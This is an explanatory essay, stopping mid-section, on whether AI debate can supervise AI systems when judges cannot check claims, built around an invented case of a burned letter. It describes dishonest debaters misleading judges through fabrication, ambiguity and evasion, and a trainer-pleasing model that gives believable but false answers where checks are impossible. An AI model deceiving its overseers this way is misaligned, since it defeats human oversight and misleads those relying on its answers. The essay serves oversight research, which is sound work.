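# Whether AI debate helps when judges cannot verify any claim directly

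## How AI debate works and what it means for a claim to be uncheckable

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Each debater is rewarded for winning. The hope is that the honest debater, which argues for the true answer and says what it believes, will win more often because its opponent has to defend a false answer while an equally able rival looks for flaws in it.

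*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed debate to address a limit on training by human feedback. People can train a system by demonstrating a task or, if they cannot perform it, by rating the system's attempts. Rating fails when the attempts contain flaws that the rater cannot see. A second system could point out the flaws, but the rater would then have to decide whether each alleged flaw is real, which may be just as hard. Someone then has to look for flaws in that criticism, and so on. Debate lets this exchange continue until it reaches something the judge can decide.

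Many factual questions, such as what a dead man wrote in a private letter or what started a fire with no witnesses, do not obviously lead to a point the judge can check. Whether debate helps with these questions depends a good deal on what the judge is missing, because a judge may be unable to verify a claim for several quite different reasons.

### One path through a tree

In the 2018 game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater has a reason to let the other's mistake pass. The debates take place during training, and a trained system can give its answer without holding one.

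Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question. If it is true, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the choice of a holiday as its running example. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A full treatment would also cover beaches, prices, the weather in February and every reply to every point, forming an enormous tree of possible arguments. The debate follows a single path down that tree. The judge can learn about the whole tree from one path only because the debaters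 are strong. Alice picked the objection she thought most likely to win, so if it fails, her other objections would probably have failed too. The paper compares this to the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot assess any single move can still count the score at the end of a game between two masters.

The path ends at a leaf claim, the last and smallest claim on which the judge must rule. It ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it. In the holiday debate, the judge might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third.

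A second example shows how far debate can narrow a dispute. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers below one million. She must also say how many of them lie below 500,000, which fixes her figure for the upper half. At least one of the two figures must be false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice splits that half the same way, Bob points again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. Until then the judge has only had to add and subtract, and now the judge tests whether that number is prime.

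In the mathematical version the judge is a fast algorithm, H, and a debate about a question q decides whether

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

This means that Alice has an opening statement she can defend against any reply from Bob, and so on through each round, until the debate ends in a transcript that H accepts. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play such debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that H judges every final transcript correctly.

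Later formal protocols put an oracle in that place. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) explain in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the oracle can stand for human judgement, search results or sensor readings. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that such analyses treat the human judgements as defining what is correct.

### What the judge has to be able to do

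When a question comes with material too large to show the judge, the debaters may reveal small pieces of it. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate works only if the debaters cannot lie about those pieces. They gave a coin flip as a counterexample. If nobody ever reveals the coin, the debaters cannot usefully debate whether it came up heads.

They also built a small game that shows how one check can keep debaters honest about many claims. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see. The debaters talk and draw rectangles on the photograph, which appear to the judge on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel, and cannot lie about its colour when doing so. Suppose Alice says that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, says it is a blade of grass, and Alice replies that grass would show green above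 or below the rectangle too. The judge checks almost none of this directly. But if Alice misstates the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal it and expose her, and if he doesn't, the judge can take that as agreement. The debaters therefore have a reason to be truthful even about pixels that are never revealed. If they couldn't reveal any, they could make the same claims without the risk of being exposed this way.

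Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, list "some checkable facts" among the requirements for a debate experiment, meaning facts that the judge can recognise as true once presented, or can look up. They also say they want to use debate on problems with no other source of truth. These statements are compatible if the judge has no other source for the final answer but can check some of the facts used to argue for it. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman includes a rule that debaters should back any contingent factual claim with evidence, such as a scientific paper or code that the judge can run. He says this keeps the debate from collapsing into invention. The judge may also remain unpersuaded and stay at 50–50.

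Recent plans still rely on this assumption. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal process, too large to carry out, in which the debaters expand the whole tree and human judges (or models imitating them) rule on every path. Debate training is meant to produce the same outputs while following only one branch. "Good human input" is therefore one of the paper's key assumptions. Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to average out over training, but systematic errors would not. In mathematics, judges' rulings can be compared with known answers. Buhl and colleagues concede that good results there may not carry over to fields without known answers, and they expect this to be among the hardest parts of the argument to establish.

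### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one of two answers, and the judge questions the expert before deciding. Half the time, the experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training by human feedback. If raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training teaches a system to sound truthful whether or not it is.

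Debate experiments usually assign each debater a side, whereas in the 2018 design both debaters could argue for the truth.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, caution that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because half the consultants argue for a falsehood. A judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, and a judge who knows a little about the subject might do better alone. Kenton and colleagues therefore also measured how well the judge answers without help, and they tested "open" consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own side. For claims the judge cannot check, the comparison with the unaided judge matters most, because debate could beat consultancy by a wide margin without making the judge more accurate than it would be alone.

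### Four ways of being unable to check

An invented case helps to distinguish these situations. In 1874 Edmund Hale agreed to sell his mill to Ruth Orme. On 3 May he sent her a letter, which she read and burned, noting in her diary that she had done so. The sale never went through. No copy of the letter exists, and no living person has read it. There is a definite answer to whether the letter called off the sale, but no one can check it by reading the letter.

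**A hidden source with verified quotations.** Suppose the letter survived in an archive that only the debaters can enter, and an archivist certifies any line they copy out. Most of the well-known debate experiments use this kind of arrangement, which researchers call information asymmetry. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories averaging some 27,700 characters. Each debater could quote up to 250 certified characters per turn, so a round could reveal about 1.8% of the story. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave debaters a tool that marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and told judges to trust only verified quotations.

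These judges couldn't read the story, but they did see evidence from it. Bowman remarks that if such a debate ran long enough, the debaters would end up quoting the whole story, and the judge could ignore their arguments and read it. When Khan and colleagues describe their results as encouraging for debate "in the absence of ground truth", they mean that nobody has labelled the right answers for use in training. Their judges still had authenticated text to go on, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes debate's advantage in this kind of experiment to the evidence it brings out from the passage.

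**Bare assertion.** In this case there is no archivist. Both debaters have read the letter, but they give conflicting reports of what it says. The judge has only their word and some background knowledge about mills and sellers, so the decision is again a coin flip unless that knowledge makes one story more plausible than the other.

The closest the experiments come to an uncheckable claim is the closed question, a factual question put to a judge without any source material. A closed question leaves the judge with nothing but the debaters' assertions only if it depends on a fact, such as a date or a melting point, that the judge neither knows nor can work out. In the "closed" tasks of Kenton and colleagues, the judge and the debaters have the same information but differ in skill. Several of those tasks involve mathematics or logic, where a judge can check the leaf claim by redoing the disputed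 step.

**Authentic but circumstantial evidence.** The judge may instead receive genuine evidence that does not contain the answer. The Ninth Circuit's *1.12 Direct and Circumstantial Evidence*, a model jury instruction from a United States federal appeals court, defines circumstantial evidence as proof of facts "from which you could find another fact". Its example is a sidewalk that is wet in the morning. Overnight rain could have wet it, but so could a garden hose, so jurors can be certain that the sidewalk is wet and still be wrong to conclude that it rained.

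In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built debates of this kind from detective stories. One debater accuses the culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect, before a judge who has not read the story. Both draw on the same fixed pool of facts, which they may interpret freely but not add to. Because the facts themselves can be interpreted in competing ways, more quotation would not solve this judge's problem the way it would for the judge of a hidden text.

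**A fact that nobody has observed.** Unlike a detective story, the case of Hale's letter comes with no solution. The debaters have never read the letter either. They work from the same diary and ledgers that they show the judge, and though they may interpret them better, neither debater knows the answer.

The other arrangements assume that debaters have access to the truth, but here nobody has seen the fact. Michael and colleagues define their unreliable experts as having access to the truth but possibly misreporting it. In the photograph game, Bob can call out a false pixel because he sees the picture. When nobody has seen the fact, a debater can be sincere and wrong, and its opponent cannot know that it is wrong. Honesty then depends partly on how confident a debater claims to be. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the letter called off the sale but tells the judge that it certainly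 did, it misreports its belief even if its answer is right. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance, provided it can successfully argue that the ignorance is justified. Without that condition, a debater could win every debate by saying "we can never know".

The predicaments can overlap because they depend on both what the judge gets to see and what the debaters know. Evidence can be circumstantial for the judge while the debaters know the answer, or circumstantial for everyone, as with the burned letter. Even when nobody knows the answer, the judge may or may not get to see the diary. Good results in debates with verified quotations are therefore weak evidence that debate would help with Hale's letter.

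### What remains checkable once the letter is gone

An argument about an uncheckable conclusion can still have parts that someone can check. Suppose a debater points out that, according to the bank's ledger, Orme cancelled the loan for the mill on 5 May, two days after Hale wrote. The debater needs three claims to get from this to the conclusion that the letter called off the sale.

One is the report of a trace, a present effect of a past event: the ledger exists and has that entry. Another concerns how strongly the trace bears on the conclusion. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the trace is if one answer is true than if the other is. The remaining claim is a starting probability, how likely it was that the letter called off the sale before anyone opened the ledger. Bayes' rule combines the last two:

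odds after the evidence = starting odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a quarter of failed sales like this one ended with a letter from the seller calling them off, which gives starting odds of 1 to 3. Suppose too that a buyer would cancel her loan this quickly in 60% of cases if the letter had called off the sale, and in 15% if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 4, the odds become 4 to 3, and the probability that the letter called off the sale is about 57%. The opposing debater can accept the whole ledger and reply that buyers whose purchases are failing often cancel early, so the 15% should be 30%. That lowers the ratio to 2 and the probability to 40%, which reverses the verdict. A debater who argued for even starting odds could then raise the probability to 67% and reverse the verdict again, without disputing the ledger or the new ratio.

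Some of these parts are easier to check than others. The judge can look at the ledger or a certified copy. To show how much weight the cancellation deserves, a debater could find other failed sales in the same bank's books and count how often buyers cancelled within days, with and without a withdrawal by the seller. County records might supply a starting probability in the same way. But both counts require someone to judge which other sales resemble this one, and that can't be looked up in a ledger. Depending on which part the debaters dispute, a debate about the letter may narrow to a leaf claim that the judge can easily check or to one that the judge must decide with little more than intuition.

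Irving and colleagues saw part of this difficulty. For arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence, they suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated that confidence. They added that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that the idea needs experiments. Because a debate follows only one line of evidence, they also suggested having one debater summarise the many lines and letting the other challenge any item in the summary. They said this works perfectly when the items combine in a simple way, such as addition.

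The logarithms of likelihood ratios do combine that way, provided the traces are independent given each possible answer. The diary and the ledger may not be independent. If Orme burned the letter and cancelled the loan in the same fit of temper, a debater who adds the evidence from both counts that fit of temper twice.

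## The case that debate cannot work without checkable claims

Suppose the diary and the ledger are gone as well as Hale's letter. Two debaters read the letter before Orme burned it, and the judge has only their word for its contents. On the most pessimistic view of debate, this judge would do just as well by ignoring the debaters. The best argument for that view is a short proof that covers every rule the judge could use and holds no matter how able the debaters are.

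### The same game whatever the letter said

Alice wins if the judge rules "yes, the letter called off the sale", and Bob wins if the judge rules "no". Fix any rule that turns a finished transcript into a verdict. The rule can reward detail or punish evasion, and it can leave some verdicts to a coin toss. The proof needs two conditions:

- Alice and Bob can each make the same statements whatever the letter said.
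- Apart from the transcript, the judge sees nothing that depends on what the letter said.

Whether or not the letter called off the sale, the possible transcripts are the same, and the rule gives each one the same verdict. Alice still wants "yes" and Bob still wants "no", so they are playing the same game in both cases.

Because one debater's gain is the other's loss, this game has a value. Here the value is v, the probability of a "yes" when both debaters play as well as they can. Alice can guarantee herself at least v, and Bob can stop her from getting more. Since the game is the same in both worlds, so is v. The judge is right with probability v if the letter called off the sale and with probability 1 − v if it did not. With even starting odds,

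accuracy = v/2 + (1 − v)/2 = 1/2.

A cleverer rule doesn't help the judge, because a liar can copy any habit of honest speakers that the judge rewards. Suppose the judge believes whoever describes the letter in more detail. Alice recites a paragraph in which Hale apologises and mentions a better offer from a cousin. Bob recites an equally long one in which Hale fixes a day for handing over the keys. One of them is remembering and the other is inventing, but each could have produced either paragraph whatever the letter said. If the judge starts to favour debaters who admit that they have forgotten the exact wording, both will say they have forgotten it.

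The same reasoning applies to longer debates. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate as a zero-sum game in which the judge, after the last argument, runs an experiment whose result can depend on the facts. In the version they analyse most closely, the judge can test any single feature of the world. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of that analysis because an opponent could point out a lie, and the judge could then test it and penalise the liar. Under these rules, if an answer depends on ten features, ten rounds are enough, because either debater can reveal all ten. Without the experiment, accuracy stays at one half however many rounds there are.

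Uneven starting odds change the judge's accuracy but not the conclusion. At starting odds of 1 to 3, as before, the judge's accuracy is 0.25v + 0.75(1 − v). This is highest when v is zero, where the judge always answers "no" and is right 75% of the time. If the debaters persuade the judge to answer "yes" in 40% of cases, accuracy falls to 55%, which is 20 percentage points lower than if the judge had ignored the debate and always answered "no".

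The proof extends to events that leave some trace, which may be most events. Suppose that, whatever the debaters do, the chance of anything the judge might see differs between the two worlds by at most δ. Then the two values also differ by at most δ, and with even starting odds accuracy cannot exceed 1/2 + δ/2. With the ledger restored, if buyers cancel their loans quickly at the same rates as before, 60% with a withdrawal and 15% without one, δ is 0.45 and the ceiling is 72.5%. A judge who knows those two rates can reach 72.5% from the ledger alone by answering "yes" if Orme cancelled. Debate could still help a judge who doesn't know how to weigh the ledger entry, provided the judge can check what the debaters say about its weight.

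### Cheap talk, with one adviser and with two

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make freely, whether or not they are true. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An informed sender reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Both know that they prefer somewhat different actions.

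Cheap talk can still carry information in this model. Suppose the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to pick an action equal to that number, and the sender wants the action to be 0.1 higher. The sender cannot credibly report the exact number, because the receiver would expect exaggeration, but can credibly report whether it is below or above 0.3. The receiver responds to "below" with 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the number is exactly 0.3, the sender's ideal action is 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the sender gains nothing by misreporting. As the gap between the two preferred actions grows, the reports get coarser, and at a gap of 0.25 or more they carry no information.

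What makes the reports credible is that the sender's preferred action depends on the facts. Alice wants "yes" whatever the letter said. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, lists a sender who always wants the same action among the cases in which no equilibrium is informative. (An equilibrium in which the messages carry no information is called a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one.)

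Debate adds a second adviser with opposite interests in the hope of fixing this. In economic models, a second adviser often helps. Wolitzky describes an arrangement called "shooting the senders", in which the receiver responds to conflicting reports by taking an action that both advisers dislike, so both report truthfully. A debate judge has no such action, because any verdict that hurts Alice helps Bob. If Alice says the letter called off the sale and Bob says it did not, the judge would have to rule for Alice to deter Bob from lying and for Bob to deter Alice. A trainer could drop the zero-sum rule and penalize both debaters whenever they disagree, but agreeing on a falsehood would then be as safe for them as agreeing on the truth.

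*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) gives a more encouraging result. A decision maker hears in turn from two experts who both know the facts. If their biases point in opposite directions, consulting both is better than consulting one, sometimes even when neither would reveal anything alone. The abstract of the published version (2001) adds that a chance for rebuttal can lead the experts to reveal everything. But these experts still want the decision to follow the facts, only shifted to one side. Krishna and Morgan found that if both are "extremists", with biases that are too large, they reveal nothing, together or separately. A debater rewarded only for winning is even more extreme, because it wants the same verdict whatever the facts are.

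The closest published result about AI debate comes from Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), who prove in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that competition between debaters does not guarantee any improvement over what the judge could have concluded at the outset. Their result is for the worst equilibrium, and they suggest that experiments in which debate helped, including those of Khan and colleagues, reached a better one. In the burned-letter case, the equal-value proof rules out a better equilibrium. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game has the same value, so if both debaters know the same things and can say anything, no equilibrium gives the judge more than the starting odds do. Khan and colleagues' debaters could not say anything they liked, because neither side could fake a verified quotation.

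Chen and colleagues also tested competing debaters on whether an AI-written response contained a mistake. For four of six pairs of models, the debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, on a measure that gives extra weight to catching mistakes. The judge could read the response, so this result is evidence that debaters can mislead a judge, but it provides little evidence about uncheckable facts. Chen and colleagues propose rewarding each debater for how much its messages reveal about the true answer. That would give debaters a reason to be informative, but a trainer who doesn't know what Hale wrote cannot calculate the reward. Chen and colleagues prompted the models to collaborate but did not train them on such a reward.

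### How the truth could get back in

The proof is valid, so anyone who expects debate to help with an uncheckable question has to reject one of its assumptions.

**The judge knows something about the case.** Suppose the judge remembers seeing Hale order new millstones a week after he wrote the letter, but has never connected this with the sale. Alice, arguing for "yes", can point out that Hale was very unlikely to buy new stones for the mill if he still expected to hand it over.

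The judge can now use a fact they had remembered all along. But if the debaters also know about the millstones, the proof applies again with the order as part of the starting point, and debate can do no better than a judge who had already drawn every conclusion from that starting point. Human judges rarely have, so debate can still help by showing them conclusions they missed. In mathematics, where the answer may follow from things the judge already accepts, this is the whole benefit of debate.

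**Some evidence cannot be forged.** If an archivist certifies copied lines, Alice can produce one calling off the sale only if Hale wrote it. The facts then limit what a debater can show, which Wolitzky gives as the difference between cheap talk and the economic models of hard evidence. In those models, a sender can withhold evidence but not fake it.

**Lies are harder to construct than truths.** The proof assumes that a false account takes no more effort than a true one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats effortless lying and impossible lying as the two ends of a continuum, and real debaters probably fall somewhere between them. Suppose that in a fifth of debates the false account contains a slip that the opponent can show the judge, true accounts never contain one, and the judge guesses when no slip is shown. The honest side then wins 60% of the time.

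*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some evidence that current models argue better when they are sincere. The experiment used questions with no established answer, so it can show an advantage for sincerity but not for truth. The advantage also may not last, because debate is meant for supervising very capable systems, which should make fewer slips. An account of one short letter is also easy to keep consistent. There is little here to support Irving and colleagues' hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because Bob can call Alice's account a lie just as easily when it is true.

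**Someone may check later.** A trainer could hold back part of the reward until more evidence appears. If a copy of the disputed document turns up in one case in fifty, and lying raises a debater's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, then a penalty of more than 25 times the reward for winning makes lying a losing strategy on average. No copy of Hale's letter will ever turn up, so the penalty deters only a debater that cannot tell this case from the others.

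**The debaters know different things.** Suppose the letter said only whether Hale would follow his brother's advice or defy it. Alice has read the letter, and Bob knows what the brother advised. If all the combinations are equally likely, neither can tell which lie would help, so neither gains by lying, and the judge can work out the answer from their two reports. But Alice has a reason to report defiance as soon as she suspects that the brother favoured the sale. Two copies of one model with the same documents would not have this difference in knowledge.

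### The visitor who played Fortnite

In 2022 a critic of debate posted a thought experiment on an online forum for AI safety research. A time traveller arrives in 1800 and says, "Today I played Fortnite", an online video game. An equally knowledgeable opponent denies it, and a person from 1800 must judge. The critic argued that to accept the claim, the judge would have to accept that electricity, computers and the internet exist, and could verify almost none of this.

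A reply in the comments pointed out that the judge doesn't have to understand the whole argument. A vast tree of arguments, perhaps with 2^1000 branching points, supports every part of the claim using only what the judge already knows or can easily test. The debate follows a single path through this tree. If the opponent denies that electricity exists, that path might end at the claim that two balloons rubbed on hair will push each other slightly apart. The judge can test that, and can take the opponent's failure to find a flaw elsewhere as a reason to trust the rest.

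The critic came to accept most of this, and the two agreed that whether debate works depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also agreed that a short debate can reward deception. For example, if the accepted theory of physics were wrong, a liar could easily argue from it while the honest debater ran out of time to explain a better one.

The reply is a good answer to the worry about electricity, because electricity follows general laws that also held in 1800 and have consequences the judge could observe. But the traveller's claim that he played Fortnite today is about one person's morning. If he arrived in 1800 with no phone or other sign of how he had spent that morning, every experiment the judge could run would come out the same whether he had played Fortnite or read a book.

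The reply's rules make this worse for the honest side. The opponent gets one line of attack and loses if it switches to another. The traveller can use the balloons to refute an opponent who denies electricity, so a competent opponent will grant electricity, computers and the game itself, and deny only that the traveller played it that day. The traveller can add that the match began at nine and that his team came third, but the judge cannot check those claims either. A larger tree would only add more claims that the judge cannot check. If the traveller had a phone with a record of the match, the path could end at something the judge can inspect.

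The reply therefore assumes a tree of claims that ends in ones the judge can settle, which the burned letter case lacks. Formal work on debate needs something similar. In the protocol of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, Bob answers a false claim by identifying a flawed sub-claim for the human judge. The critic's other example, a dispute about nature and nurture that might need studies lasting several generations, is a milder problem because the claim can be checked, though only long after the verdict.

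### Inaccessible information

In *Inaccessible Information* (2020), Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, reached related doubts through a different argument. He imagines a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. A trainer can compare its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may have to represent what she is thinking, but the trainer cannot directly check a report of her thoughts.

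Christiano counts information as accessible if people can check it themselves using other accessible information, or if a model trained on something they can check also gets that information right. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next month correctly. He calls this second route "dicey". He counts all other information as inaccessible.

A trainer who cannot check every claim might reward a model for correct answers to checkable questions and for plausible, consistent answers to the rest. One policy that scores well is to report what the model believes. Another is to give whichever answer will please the trainer most. This second policy gives true answers to checkable questions, because those score best, and answers the trainer will find believable to the rest. Christiano argues that once a model understands its training well enough, the second policy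 will score at least as well as the first, and it may also be simpler to learn. A weak model might carry it out badly, since lies may be harder to construct than true answers.

This resembles the equal-value proof with one speaker instead of two. The trainer can base a score only on what they can see, so the score cannot separate two policies that look the same to them. A debate judge's verdict is a score of this kind. Christiano thought it implausible that either debate or iterated amplification, a related method he had developed, could solve alignment at scale on its own, because there would eventually be knowledge it could not bring out. He knew of no other approach that had made progress on this problem, so he did not consider it a special weakness of either method, and he still considered amplification the best concrete plan available.

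Unlike the burned letter, his examples involve facts with observable effects. A model learns about Alice's thoughts because they affect what she says and does. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* offers a similar case, a society that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. The society trains a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the model then predicts the planets' positions accurately. Nobody there can directly check an explanation of why the planets move, but a judge could ask two debaters with rival explanations where a newly sighted comet will be next month. If their predictions differ, the judge can wait and check them against the comet's position. If the explanations agree about every comet and everything else the judge could ever observe, the judge again has to choose between one debater's word and the other's.

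## The case that the honest side keeps an advantage

People who expect debate to work can accept the equal-value proof as mathematics. They dispute its assumption that a liar can say anything an honest debater could say, with no extra effort and no risk of a slip. In 2018, Irving and colleagues supposed instead that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

The honest side may have an advantage because a debater with a false answer has to defend every claim it makes in support, while its opponent has to refute only one. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to apply this strictly, so that one exposed flaw loses the debate whatever else the debater has said. In debating contests, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving an opponent's points unanswered. Some judges may find the strict rule unnatural. If a debater makes one moving argument and one misleading one, a judge may still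 believe the first after the opponent has exposed the second.

### Why a false account might give itself away

Suppose again that both debaters have read Hale's letter and that the judge has no ledger, diary or certified copy. The judge still knows things about the world and remembers what each debater has said. Bob, who is lying, says the letter invited Orme to collect the keys at the mill on 20 May, but the judge happens to know that a flood had closed the only road to the mill from April until June. Alice doesn't need to know about the flood. Hale knew about it when he wrote, so an accurate report of his letter will fit the closed road, while Bob's invention fits only the facts he thought of.

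Each further question gives the dishonest debater another chance to contradict something the judge knows or has already heard. Suppose each invented answer has a 5% chance of doing so, true answers never do, and the judge guesses when no contradiction appears. After one question, the honest side wins 52.5% of debates. After twenty, the chance of at least one contradiction is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the honest side wins 82%. Honest debaters misremember things too. If 2% of their answers also contradict something, and the judge guesses when both sides or neither have done so, the honest side wins 65% after twenty questions, still well above chance.

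The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that every answer carries a new risk. Bob has also read the letter, so he can report the greeting, the family news and the complaint about a bad knee exactly as Hale wrote them, and change only the sentence about the sale. Nineteen of his twenty answers are then true. More questions help only if the changed sentence has consequences that the judge knows something about. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for facts that are connected to many other facts. In a photograph, a lie about one patch has to agree with the patches around it, but a sentence in a private letter may have few such connections.

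Irving and colleagues measured how much a liar loses by having to commit to a story. Two AI debaters saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, an image classifier that had learned to recognise digits from a handful of pixels. The debaters took turns revealing genuine pixels, six in all. The honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the liar could leave its claim open and win if the judge guessed any wrong digit. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. The committed liar could still choose whichever false digit worked best, so it did worse because it could not adapt its story as the game went on.

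Many of the successful lies were claims that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. The rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke, so an honest debater who knew the digit was a 5 could not show the judge the blank spot where an 8 would have had a line. Every revealed pixel was also genuine, so the experiment supports commitment combined with hard evidence, and the judge of the burned letter has much less than that.

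### Pinning the liar down

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described testing the hypothesis on people. During the second half of 2019, their team at OpenAI staged debates about physics problems between people who understood the problems well and stood in for advanced AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer, the other defended a clearly worse one, and a judge who lacked their understanding had to choose. One problem was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.) The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. They set the target this far above guessing because they were looking for rules that put dishonesty at a systematic disadvantage.

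Free-form debates did not come close to that standard, even when intelligent and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. An honest debater would know where the flaw was but could not get the liar to discuss it. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the result would change if the density of the ice varied, and the liar pretended not to understand and asked a question of its own. Liars also gained by choosing how to break the problem down. Within a misleading framework, they could reach the wrong answer through claims that were each true, leaving the opponent no lie to refute.

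The team responded by giving the debates a fixed structure. In each round, each debater wrote a short argument of a few claims, then objected to the other's. A debater could concede or contest an objection, and one contested objection became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. Liars could no longer change the subject, but they used ambiguity instead.

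In the iceberg example, a liar argues that when the trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over the side. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does come to displace more water, but it doesn't follow that any spills. Water would spill if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. So the liar means the ice alone when the opponent attacks the premise, and the ice and air together when the opponent attacks the inference. An honest debater limited to 250 characters has trouble explaining this switch to someone new to the subject. Judges could not simply rule against anyone who spoke ambiguously, because honest debaters did too.

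The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier version of its opponent. In the form meant for AI systems it runs as follows:

1. The liar writes its argument, and the organisers keep a copy of the liar as it was at that moment.
2. The honest debater asks the copy, in at most 200 characters, whether "the iceberg" includes the air.
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters. It has seen nothing of the later debate, so it cannot tell which meaning will turn out to be convenient.
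4. The honest debater may repeat the question to other fresh copies, perhaps ten times, and choose which answer to show the judge.
5. The honest debater picks its target. If the copies usually mean the ice alone, it attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they usually include the air, it points out that the air escaped and did not sink. If they contradict one another, it shows the judge the contradiction.

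Cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the chosen exchange. Barnes and colleagues report that, in the mathematical model, it extends the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The liar has to fix every detail of such a solution in advance or risk self-contradiction when the opponent asks about one. The argument requires the debaters to be copies of each other, so that each can predict how the other will answer.

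Barnes and colleagues could not copy a human debater, so they approximated the rule with good-faith backtracking. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters returned to the round it concerned, the opponent confirmed the answer, and they replayed the debate from there. The researchers also proposed a version with teams of two, in which one partner would wait outside the room and play the uninformed copy, but they had not tested it. They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical cases, but thought a mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because each debater wants its copies to agree with one another but also to be unpredictable to an opponent who is also a copy. The exercises then stalled because some arguments were too complicated for either debater to find the flaw in them.

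The team deliberately used only questions that a judge could in principle settle by following the physics. It had trouble with a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the coiled-spring toys, because videos showed what happened but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. Barnes and colleagues write that they neither expect nor require debate to work when a debater has empirical evidence but doesn't understand the cause. Someone who read Hale's letter before Orme burned it is in a worse position. They know what it said because they saw it, but they have no video to show the judge and no explanation from which the judge could work out the contents.

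Cross-examination can still catch a lie about an event that nobody else saw. In the story of Susanna, which some Bibles include in the Book of Daniel, two elders swear that they saw her with a lover under a tree in her garden. Daniel questions them separately, and one names a mastic tree while the other names an oak. This contradiction discredits their accusation, even though Daniel has no way to check what happened in the garden.

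An AI debater should be harder to catch this way. The elders failed because they had not agreed on a tree. If Bob composes a complete false letter before anyone copies him, every copy of Bob remembers it, just as every copy of Alice remembers the real one. The two sides' answers are then equally consistent, and the equal-value proof applies again. A language model could write a one-page letter in seconds. Cross-examination favours the honest side when the questions cover details that the honest debater remembers and the liar has not prepared. A year of correspondence allows far more such questions than a single page does.

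### What economists have proved

Economists have studied when rival interested parties will reveal the truth to someone who knows less than they do. Several of their theorems assume hard evidence, which a party can withhold but not forge, and are therefore much more favorable to debate than the cheap-talk results.

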